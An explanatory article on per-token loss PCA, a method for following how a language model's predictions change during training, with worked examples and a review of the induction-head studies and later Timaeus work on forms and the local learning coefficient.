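# Per-token loss PCA: following how a language model changes during training

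## How token losses become a path through training

Per-token loss PCA is a method for following how a language model's predictions change during training. It measures how well successive saved copies of the model predict the same set of tokens (words and word fragments). Each copy's results make up one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for reducing many variables to a few, projects these points onto two dimensions, and connecting them in training order gives a path. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method for language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found that the path turns in the same short period in which structures called induction heads form inside the model.

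### Tokens, losses and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Training consists of comparing these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusting the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that this token becomes more probable. The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

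$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 100%, 2 if the probability is about 13.5%, and 4 if it is about 1.8%.

Developers usually track the mean of these losses over a large number of tokens. It falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, in a curve so regular that simple formulas predict it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and followed the losses of fixed tokens in a validation set. A typical token's loss instead stays on a high plateau, drops over a short interval and settles on a lower plateau. Different tokens drop at different times, but the same token tended to drop at about the same time when the researchers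 repeated the training with other random seeds. Many tokens drop early and progressively fewer drop late, so averaging their losses produces a smooth curve. The mean therefore doesn't show which tokens a model is learning at any moment, and per-token loss PCA is one way to recover some of that information.

To study training after the fact, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Olsson and colleagues, who call them snapshots, saved one every 50 steps for their small models, 200 in all, over a run of 10,000 steps and roughly 10 billion tokens. Their larger models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, mostly at step numbers that double each time, from step 32 to step 131,072.

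### In-context learning and induction heads

Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start, because the model has more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning, though other researchers often use the term more narrowly, for a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their 2022 paper measures it as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative number means more in-context learning. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but the 500th token is near the end of the study's 512-token texts, and by the 50th a reader can already tell the language and the type of document.

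An induction head is one mechanism that produces such an improvement. The models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain several attention heads. At every position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings information from them to the current one. An induction head follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]: when token A appears again, the head makes B, the token that followed it earlier, more probable. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word statistics don't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and its output raises that token's score.

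This takes two layers of attention. At the second A, the head must attend to the position that holds B, which is identified by the token before it. But a head scores each position using only the contents of that position and the one it attends from, and in the first layer the position of B contains no information about the preceding A. A head in an earlier layer therefore has to copy information about each token into the next position. A head in a later layer can then attend to the position marked "preceded by A" and copy B from it. A transformer with one attention layer cannot perform both steps, so it is a natural control.

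Such a head lowers the loss on tokens that continue a repeated pattern, but can raise it where a token that appeared earlier is now followed by a different one. These two effects partly cancel in the mean loss.

### Comparing behaviour instead of weights

Weights are a poor basis for comparing models, even though they are the most direct record of training. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Two training runs can therefore reach the same behaviour with weights that look unrelated. Models of different sizes can't be compared weight by weight, because their lists of weights differ in length.

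Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, got round this by comparing what networks compute. A function is defined by its outputs for every possible input, and its outputs on a finite sample of inputs approximate it. For each partly trained network, they joined all its outputs on a test set into one long vector, which gives the network's position in what they called function space. They did this for 100 networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, half of which had first been trained without labels. They then mapped all the vectors together into two dimensions, using t-SNE, which preserves local neighbourhoods, and Isomap, which gives more weight to global structure. The two groups of networks started in different regions of function space and stayed there.

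Olsson and colleagues credit this work for the core idea. Their reference list gives a shorter conference paper of the same title, but the journal article sets out the procedure. They replaced the full outputs, which for a language model would include a probability for each of tens of thousands of vocabulary entries at every position, with losses on chosen tokens. They also replaced the two nonlinear techniques with PCA, so each axis is a list of token losses and readers can see which tokens it involves. Later work, such as *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), applies PCA to model outputs.

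*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the choice between weights and behaviour matters. The study used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Each checkpoint's behaviour was described by the log-probabilities it gave to 10,000 whole texts. Late in training, the squared distance travelled by the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance in behaviour grew only with about the 0.2 power. At that rate, ten times as many steps increase the squared distance in behaviour by a factor of only about 1.6. A plot of the weights would have shown steady movement while the models' predictions were hardly changing. The weights also had to be mapped separately for each model, with arbitrary orientation, whereas a joint PCA of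 the log-probability vectors put all five model sizes on common axes, where their paths largely overlapped in the leading components.

Function space can also miss changes in the model. A checkpoint's position depends entirely on its token losses on the chosen texts, so a change that affects none of those losses doesn't move it.

### The calculation

The 2022 procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 texts at random from the dataset, each 512 tokens long. In each text choose one position at random. Texts and positions then stay the same for every checkpoint of every model.
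2. Run a checkpoint on all the texts and, from each text, keep only the loss at the chosen position. The result is the checkpoint's loss vector, a list of 10,000 numbers.
3. Stack the loss vectors of all checkpoints of all models into one matrix, with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each token.
4. Apply PCA to the whole matrix, keep the first two components, and draw each model's checkpoints in order of training.

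Olsson and colleagues did this once for their small models and once for their full-scale ones. The 12 small models had one to six layers, and half of them had only attention layers. Each had 200 checkpoints, so their matrix has 2,400 rows and 10,000 columns. The six full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest had 14 checkpoints and the others had 15 each, so their matrix has 89 rows and 10,000 columns.

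Every run yields 512 losses per text, so taking one token per text discards most of the data. But tokens from one text share a subject and a vocabulary, so 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts cover far more kinds of prediction than the same number from twenty texts. Kishino and colleagues repeated their measurements for one Pythia model with a fresh random sample of 10,000 texts, and the distances between checkpoints correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. This suggests that the results depend little on which texts are drawn from a given collection, though they did not test texts of a different kind.

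The PCA itself is the textbook version, which Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set out in full. Let $X$ be the matrix, with $n$ checkpoints as rows and $p$ tokens as columns. First, centre it: from every column subtract that token's mean loss over all checkpoints,

$$X^*_{ij} = X_{ij} - \bar{x}_j, \qquad \bar{x}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_{ij}$$

Next comes the covariance matrix, which records for each pair of tokens how far their losses rise and fall together across checkpoints:

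$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\, X^{*\top} X^*$$

The principal components are the directions $a_k$ of length 1 that satisfy

$$S a_k = \lambda_k a_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \ldots$$

In the language of linear algebra these are the eigenvectors of $S$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the checkpoints along direction $a_k$. The first component is the direction along which the loss vectors vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first. A checkpoint's score on a component is its coordinate along that direction, and the explained variance is the component's share of the total:

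$$z_k = X^* a_k, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \ldots + \lambda_p}$$

The plot shows $z_1$ against $z_2$. Of all projections of the points onto a plane, this one has the smallest sum of squared distances between the original points and their projections. A singular value decomposition of $X^*$ gives the components directly, so there is no need to build the 10,000 by 10,000 covariance matrix.

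The same runs supply a second summary that is easily confused with the loss vector. Olsson and colleagues average the losses at each position over all 10,000 texts, which gives a vector of length 512. Its entry for position 500, for example, is the mean loss over the 500th tokens of all the texts. This vector shows how prediction improves along a text, and the in-context learning measure is calculated from it. It doesn't show changes on particular tokens. If a checkpoint gets better at half the tokens in position 300 and equally worse at the other half, the entry for that position stays the same. The 10,000-entry loss vector reflects that change but doesn't record the tokens' positions. The ordinary loss curve in the 2022 paper comes from averaging each row of the matrix used for the PCA.

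### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose there are only four tokens and three checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, all four losses are 4. By the second, the model has learned the first two tokens, and their losses have fallen to 2. By the third, it has also learned the other two.

| Checkpoint | Token losses | Mean loss | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
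| 2 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | −2 | 2/3 |

The column means are 8/3 for tokens 1 and 2, and 10/3 for tokens 3 and 4. Subtracting them leaves three centred rows:

- (4/3, 4/3, 2/3, 2/3)
- (−2/3, −2/3, 2/3, 2/3)
- (−2/3, −2/3, −4/3, −4/3)

Each token's loss has a variance of 4/3. The covariance is also 4/3 within each pair, because the two losses change by the same amount, and 2/3 between tokens of different pairs. Multiplying this covariance matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (4, 4, 4, 4), so (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 is a component with variance 4. Dividing by 2 makes its length 1. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 4/3 times the same vector, so (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 is a component with variance 4/3. The total variance is 16/3, so the first component explains 75% of it and the second explains 25%.

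A checkpoint's score on a component is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its centred row and the component. The first checkpoint scores (4/3 + 4/3 + 2/3 + 2/3)/2 = 2 on the first component and (4/3 + 4/3 − 2/3 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3 on the second. The other scores in the table are calculated the same way.

The path runs from (2, 2/3) to (0, −4/3) to (−2, 2/3). The first step is (−2, −2) and the second is (−2, 2). Their dot product is 4 − 4 = 0, so they meet at a right angle. The path turns when the model stops improving on one group of tokens and starts improving on another. Meanwhile, the mean loss falls evenly from 4 to 3 to 2. A second model whose four losses all fell together from 4 to 3 to 2 would have the same loss curve, but its path, analysed alone, would be a straight line with 100% of the variance on one component.

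In this example, the first component measures only overall improvement, because its score is always twice the mean loss minus 6. With real loss vectors, the first component usually weights tokens unequally, and a turn in the plot does not always mark a change in what the model is learning.

Whether a path bends up or down, or runs left or right, has no meaning. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that a component's sign is arbitrary, because multiplying the component by −1 gives an equally good one. Reversing the second component above turns the path upside down, with the corner at the top, but doesn't change the angle. Using log-probabilities instead of losses also only reverses the signs of the scores.

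PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so the tokens whose losses change most have the most influence on the components. If tokens 1 and 2 had started at a loss of 6 instead of 4, the first component would weight them more than three times as heavily as tokens 3 and 4, and would explain 86% of the variance. A capability that shows up in only a few tokens, or in small changes on many, may therefore hardly affect the plot. Dividing each column by its standard deviation makes all tokens count equally, but it also magnifies tokens whose loss barely changes except for noise. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend this scaling when variables have different units, which is not the case here.

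The data can also be centred in different ways. Standard PCA subtracts each token's mean, but Kishino and colleagues also subtract each checkpoint's mean when constructing their vectors, which removes overall improvement. In the four-token example, this would remove the first component and leave only the second, which contains the turn.

Pooling the models makes their paths comparable. If Olsson and colleagues had run a separate PCA for each model, every plot would have had its own axes, and two similar-looking curves might have involved quite different tokens. With one matrix, a given position means the same thing for a two-layer model as for a six-layer one. However, the axes depend on the whole collection, so adding or removing a model shifts them for all the others. Olsson and colleagues also analyzed the small and full-scale models separately, so one can compare the shapes of the two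 groups' paths but not their coordinates.

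## What the method showed about induction heads

The 2022 study began when Chris Olah, one of its authors, noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He looked for the token losses that changed most across it and connected the bump to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then analysed 34 transformers in four series: small attention-only models, small models that also have MLP layers (which process each position separately), full-scale models, and models with a modified attention mechanism. They trained each model only once, so the study can't show how much the results vary from run to run.

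### Four changes in one window

Early in training, in-context learning rises abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Because loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, as a geometric mean over texts). Before the rise, the ratio is below 1.17.

After the rise, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 stays roughly constant for the rest of training, and it is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text, so their loss is lower by about the same amount at both positions. Other choices of position gave similar results.

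Induction heads appear in the same window. To detect them, Olsson and colleagues repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much of each head's attention went to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In every model with more than one layer, some heads' scores on this test jump. The mean loss also falls more steeply for a while, leaving a bump that is the only place where the loss curve isn't convex, and the path in the PCA plot turns.

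One-layer models show none of this. They can't form induction heads, their in-context learning stays low, and their path has no such turn.

The researchers chose the window from how fast in-context learning was rising, and only then marked it on the PCA plots, so they did not pick it to fit the turn. But the four observations are less independent than they look, because the in-context learning measure, the loss curve and the PCA path all summarise the losses of the same checkpoints on the same 10,000 texts. Only the attention test uses other data. The PCA plot shows the direction of change, which the loss curve does not. The bump in the loss curve shows that the average loss fell faster for a time, while the turn in the PCA path suggests that the mix of improving tokens changed. Neither the bump nor the turn identifies the part of the model responsible.

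### Which predictions improve and which get worse

To get a first look at the changes behind the turn, Olsson and colleagues compared losses on the opening of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the window. Most of the differences were on tokens that occur several times in the passage. For example, "The Dursleys" is four tokens, and the loss on the last one, "leys", drops sharply over the window when the name has occurred before.

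The loss on "Potter" rises where "Mrs Potter" first appears in the passage. "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times before that, so the model now predicts "D", the first token of "Dursley". This error is stronger evidence for an induction head than the other example. An induction head would explain both, but many other kinds of learning would also help a model predict a name it has already seen, while few would make it worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs".

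Olsson and colleagues call the passage "anecdata" and offer it only as an illustration. Their systematic test uses the full loss vectors.

### Connecting the change to particular heads

The test compares two differences between loss vectors. One is the change over the phase change itself. Let $\ell_{\text{start}}$ and $\ell_{\text{end}}$ be a model's loss vectors at the first and last checkpoints of the window. The before-and-after vector is their difference, scaled to length 1:

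$$b = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

The other is the change that results from removing one attention head $h$ from a checkpoint. If $\ell$ is the checkpoint's ordinary loss vector and $\ell_{-h}$ its loss vector without the head, the attribution score is

$$s_h = b \cdot (\ell_{-h} - \ell)$$

Induction heads have negative scores, which means that removing one moves the model's predictions back towards where they were before the phase change.

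An invented example with two tokens shows how the score can differ from the change in mean loss. Over the phase change, the loss on "leys" falls by 4 and the loss on "Potter" rises by 3. The difference is (−4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the before-and-after vector (−0.8, 0.6). If removing a head raises the loss on "leys" by 2 and lowers the loss on "Potter" by 1, the score is (−0.8 × 2) + (0.6 × −1) = −2.2. The removal therefore undoes 2.2 of the 5 units of movement, or 44%. The mean loss falls by 0.5 over the phase change and rises by 0.5 when the head is removed, so judged by the mean alone, the removal would seem to have reversed the phase change completely.

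The before-and-after vector describes one model, unlike the principal components, which are computed from all the models in the matrix. Projected onto the PCA plane, the vector points straight from the start of the highlighted stretch of the path to its end. The test therefore links particular heads to the direction in which the model was moving, including movement that a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

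The score combines the size of a head's effect with its direction, so a head with a large, poorly aligned effect can score the same as one with a small, well-aligned effect. Removing any useful head could also produce a somewhat negative score, because removal raises many losses, whereas most losses fall between any two checkpoints this early in training. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that is not an induction head, and that develops in the second half of training, also resembles reversing the phase change. Olsson and colleagues list this head among their unexplained findings.

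### What head removal establishes

To remove a head, the researchers first run the intact model and record where every head attends. They then run it again with that head's output set to zero and all heads forced to attend as they did before. The removed head no longer supplies information to later layers, but its influence on where later heads attend remains. The procedure will therefore tend to understate the importance of the earlier heads that induction heads depend on, because those earlier heads work largely by influencing where induction heads attend.

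Olsson and colleagues made more than 50,000 such removals and also measured their effect on in-context learning. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appears to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For most other heads, removal increased the measure of in-context learning. This is probably because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the preceding text. When a removal damages the model's ability to use general knowledge, the preceding text makes a difference for more tokens.

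The evidence is strongest in attention-only models because their output, apart from a rescaling, is a sum of contributions from the heads and a term that depends only on the current token. That term can't use earlier context, so any in-context learning has to come from the heads. MLP layers make the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. An MLP layer might work adequately with either of two heads, so removing one would hide its importance. It might also malfunction when a head is removed, even if that head had no meaningful role. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat the removals in small models with MLPs as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. They didn't remove heads in the full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size, so the evidence there is mainly correlational.

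Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a further check on two-layer attention-only models in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Redwood's researchers replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attends to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by deleting the head, so exact copying accounts for most, but not all, of what these heads do. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

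### Making induction possible in one layer

Removing a head shows what it contributes once it exists. Testing whether the formation of induction heads causes the rise in in-context learning requires changing how the model is trained. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also distinguishes the timing of the two changes from a test that intervenes on the formation of the heads.

Olsson and colleagues made such a change with what they call a smeared-key architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each available position. In an ordinary first layer, the key at position $j$ contains nothing about the token at $j-1$. The modified models remove this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

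$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h$$

Each head learns a number $\alpha^h$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the head behaves normally, and at 0 it uses only the previous token's key. With a low value, a single head can find the position that follows an earlier A and copy the B at that position.

The researchers trained one-layer and two-layer versions, each alongside an ordinary model. If induction heads were the main mechanism, the one-layer version should go through the phase change and the two-layer version should do so earlier than usual. If they were one of several mechanisms, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer version did go through the phase change, and the two-layer version did so earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

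A one-layer model with smeared keys goes through the phase change even though it has only one attention layer. This also weakens a rival explanation raised by Olsson and colleagues, that the phase change happens when a model learns to combine its layers in general and that induction heads are just one product of that ability. The rival explanation could still hold for larger models, where many other combinations of heads may form at the same time. Smeared keys also make the previous token available for purposes other than induction, so the intervention does not isolate induction perfectly.

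The experiment is less direct evidence about per-token loss PCA, because Olsson and colleagues report when the phase change occurs in the modified models but don't describe the shape of those models' PCA paths. The evidence linking induction heads to the turn is therefore their coincidence in time and the before-and-after vector.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later studied the process in a much simpler setting, a small synthetic task in which 19 numbers describe the state of the model. Three of them grow much larger than the others during training, and together they make up an induction head. The training loss drops as the head emerges. When the researchers allowed only those three numbers to vary, the head emerged in much the same way, and slightly sooner. In this task, then, an induction head can form without any other mechanism, though a model trained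 on natural text has many more things to learn at once.

### The date of the window and the training schedule

The 2022 paper gives two dates for the phase change. The main text puts it between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but the description of the small models says approximately 1 to 3 billion. (In the web edition, Olsson and colleagues give the second figure as "13 billion", evidently because a dash went missing: the small models saw only about 10 billion tokens in all.)

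The discrepancy affects which scheduled change in the training settings coincides with the window. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. At about 5 billion, the researchers reduced weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights. A window of 1 to 3 billion tokens includes the end of the learning-rate increase, and a window of 2.5 to 5 billion ends at about the time weight decay was reduced. The main text's claim that the window doesn't correspond to any scheduled change is thus too strong for the small models.

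Warm-up is unlikely to have caused the phase change, though it may well affect its timing. One-layer models had the same warm-up and showed no turn, and the two-layer smeared-key model changed earlier than its counterpart on an identical schedule.

### Shared data and single runs

Models trained on the same dataset received its texts in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have caused similar changes in all of them at the same point in training. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this by training another set of small models only on internet books, and those models went through the phase change in the same way.

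*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives more direct evidence against the idea that a special stretch of data produces induction heads. The study estimated which training samples contributed most to the heads' formation and found them spread evenly over training rather than clustered around the transition. Induction still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window where the heads normally emerge. The heads seem to form once the model has seen enough suitable text, regardless of which samples it comes from.

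Shared settings are a subtler problem. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of texts per training step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per text). They found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form follows

$$N = T\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

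where $T$ is a constant. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. Doubling the batch size delays the heads by a factor of about 1.5 in tokens, while the number of parameters had no significant effect. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore specific to one training set-up, and other work that Aoyama and colleagues cite puts the transition anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion.

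In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that two sharp transitions were unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, which is a good argument for some connection between the transitions within each model. But their models had the same context size and, in early training, about the same number of tokens per step, so models of different sizes should reach the transition at similar times anyway. The agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than 34 independent experiments would be.

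Later evidence is reassuring about the lack of repeated runs. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their configurations with three random seeds each, and the point in training at which induction heads formed varied little. This result does not measure how much the shape of a PCA path varies between seeds.

### Copying and other in-context learning

The 2022 paper's broadest claim is that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. In support, Olsson and colleagues describe heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also perform more abstract tasks. One helps to translate between English, French and German. Another, given lines of text with category labels, directs about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. These examples show that some induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of a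 large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim by removing the incentive to copy. It compared two models with 1 billion parameters, one trained normally and one trained with HAPAX, a method that ignores the loss on any token an induction head could predict. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the HAPAX model copied poorly because of which tokens were excluded.

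The HAPAX model had no abrupt phase change, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the attention test for induction, compared with 12 in the normal model. It could still learn from examples in its prompt. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with their capitals, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time. The scores are low and the main comparison uses one seed, though two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

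Removing the incentive to copy also removed the phase change, which supports the 2022 account's claim that the formation of induction heads drives it. But another part of that account is weaker, because its measure of in-context learning mostly measures copying. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared even in the normal model. The turn in the PCA path may also come from copying, since the loss vectors include tokens that a model can predict that way. Recomputing the path without those tokens would test this directly.

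## From losses to model outputs: the Timaeus work

In the 2022 paper, readers find turns in the path by looking at a plot. The research group Timaeus and its collaborators tried to define such turns mathematically and relate them to stages of training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues also replaced losses with model outputs in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024).

### Losses and outputs

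At each position, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $c$ is the token that actually comes next, the per-token loss is

$$\ell = \log \sum_v e^{z_v} - z_c$$

The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose one checkpoint gives the correct token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%, and the next checkpoint swaps the last two figures. The loss is 0.69 both times, although the prediction has changed. PCA on all the logits would pick up the swap. It would also pick up changes that don't affect the prediction, such as adding 3 to every logit, which leaves every probability the same.

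When a model outputs a single number and the loss is the squared error, the loss doesn't show the direction of a mistake. Predictions that are 1 too high and 1 too low both have a loss of 1. Kishino and colleagues mapped Pythia checkpoints using the log-likelihoods of whole texts, which contain less detail than token losses. A text's log-likelihood is minus the sum of its token losses, so a decrease in loss on one token can cancel an increase on another.

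Hoogland and colleagues define their method for full outputs, but for their language model they kept only one logit for each of 10,000 tokens, each from a different text and position. They don't specify which vocabulary entry this logit belongs to, though they later treat it as the logit of the token that comes next. If so, the procedure is close to the 2022 one, since both give 10,000 numbers per checkpoint that differ only in sign and in the term $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Without that term, a rising logit doesn't necessarily mean a better prediction, because the logits of competing tokens may have risen too.

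### Trajectory PCA and forms

Trajectory PCA is PCA applied to successive states of a system. It comes from molecular dynamics, where researchers call it essential dynamics. For a network with weights $w_t$ at step $t$ and a fixed set of inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the state is the list of outputs

$$a_t = \left(f_{w_t}(x_1), \ldots, f_{w_t}(x_n)\right)$$

Hoogland and colleagues kept three principal components and smoothed the scores into a curve $\gamma(t)$, which they plotted for each pair of components. They saved 5,000 checkpoints of the language model, one every 10 steps, and used every tenth for most analyses, but they don't report how many they used for its PCA.

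Hoogland and colleagues define a turn using the osculating circle, which is the circle that best fits a smooth plane curve at a given point. The circle is smaller where the curve bends more tightly. At a vertex the fit is unusually good, typically because the bend is at its tightest or gentlest, and the curve briefly behaves as if it were orbiting the circle's centre. At a cusp the curve's first and second derivatives are both zero, and it may turn abruptly. Hoogland and colleagues treat a cusp as the limiting case of a vertex, with a circle of radius zero.

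The parabola $\gamma(t) = (t, 1 - t^2)$ has a vertex at its top, where $t = 0$. The osculating circle there has its centre at $(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$, and the squared distance from the curve to that centre is

$$t^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + t^4$$

At $t = 0.1$ this has changed only from 0.25 to 0.2501. Its first three derivatives are zero at $t = 0$, which mathematicians call contact of order four between the curve and the circle.

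A form is the corresponding object in function space. It consists of a step $t_0$ and a point $f^*$ such that

$$\frac{d^i}{dt^i}\, \lVert \gamma(t) - f^* \rVert^2 \,\Big|_{t = t_0} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3$$

The path has fourth-order contact with a sphere around $f^*$. $f^*$ is a list of outputs, so researchers can examine it like a checkpoint, even though the model never produces those outputs. To find forms in practice, Hoogland and colleagues looked for a step where all three plots have a vertex or a cusp, with centres that are projections of a single point.

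Taken exactly, the definition and this working rule are very different conditions. The definition places three equations on $f^*$, which has three coordinates, so at almost every point of a twisting curve some sphere satisfies it. The working rule is far stricter. Let $u_k$ be the difference between the path's score on component $k$ and the form's coordinate. Combining the conditions from the three plots gives, for each component separately,

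$$u_k u_k' = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (u_k')^2 + u_k u_k'' = 0$$

The first equation makes $u_k'$ zero when $u_k$ is nonzero, and the second does so when $u_k$ is zero. Every score, and so the whole path, would therefore have to stop changing at $t_0$. Hoogland and colleagues saw no such stops, so the forms they report can only be approximate. Their check, which uses the first equation, gives a rough idea of the error. Where a score isn't near a maximum or minimum, it should equal the form's coordinate. For the language model's first form, the two values are 109 and 99 on the first component. For its second form, they are −31 and −21 on the first component, and 33 and 33 on the second.

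Hoogland and colleagues suggest that a form represents a heuristic, an imperfect rule that the model can learn easily for some inputs. Training first moves the model's outputs on those inputs towards the rule. Once the model has gained what it can from the rule, its distance from $f^*$ stops shrinking, but the loss keeps falling because the model is learning other things. This would explain how a path can turn without a plateau in the loss. But they assume that the distance has the very flat minimum a form requires, and don't show why training would produce one.

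### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues used forms only to corroborate stage boundaries that they had drawn with another measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC describes how much freedom the weights have near a minimum of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

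$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. For a model with one weight and loss $w^2$, the volume is the length of an interval, $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With loss $w^4$ the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC therefore resembles a count of the weights in use, and a higher value indicates a more complex model.

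In a real network nobody can calculate this volume, so researchers sample weights near a checkpoint $w^*$ and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the mean loss on $n$ training samples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The theory covers only minima, and a mid-training checkpoint isn't one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they went beyond the theory, though their estimates were stable in practice. They placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off. A program found these places after they had chosen how much to smooth the curve and how flat it had to be.

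### Stages and forms in a language model

The language model has two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it once, for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, and found five stages.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development | Form near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Common pairs of tokens | None |
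| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences | Step 7,000 |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token | None |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads | Step 17,700 |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None found | None |

The developments come from separate tests. For example, the model's predictions were closest to the actual frequencies of token pairs at about step 900. Removing token position information made no difference until then, but raised the loss afterwards. Part of the mechanism for induction formed earlier than the table suggests. The heads that later performed induction began to use one another's output near the start of the second stage, before their attention patterns changed.

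Two of the four boundaries have a form nearby. To interpret the first form, Hoogland and colleagues looked for tokens with extreme values in $f^*$. Values are mostly high where the next token starts a new word with a space, and low where it continues the current word. They summarise the heuristic as a preference for short words. This interpretation applies almost equally to the first principal component, because the form's coordinates are (99, −5, 14). The form therefore lies close to the first axis, and the same tokens will have extreme values in both.

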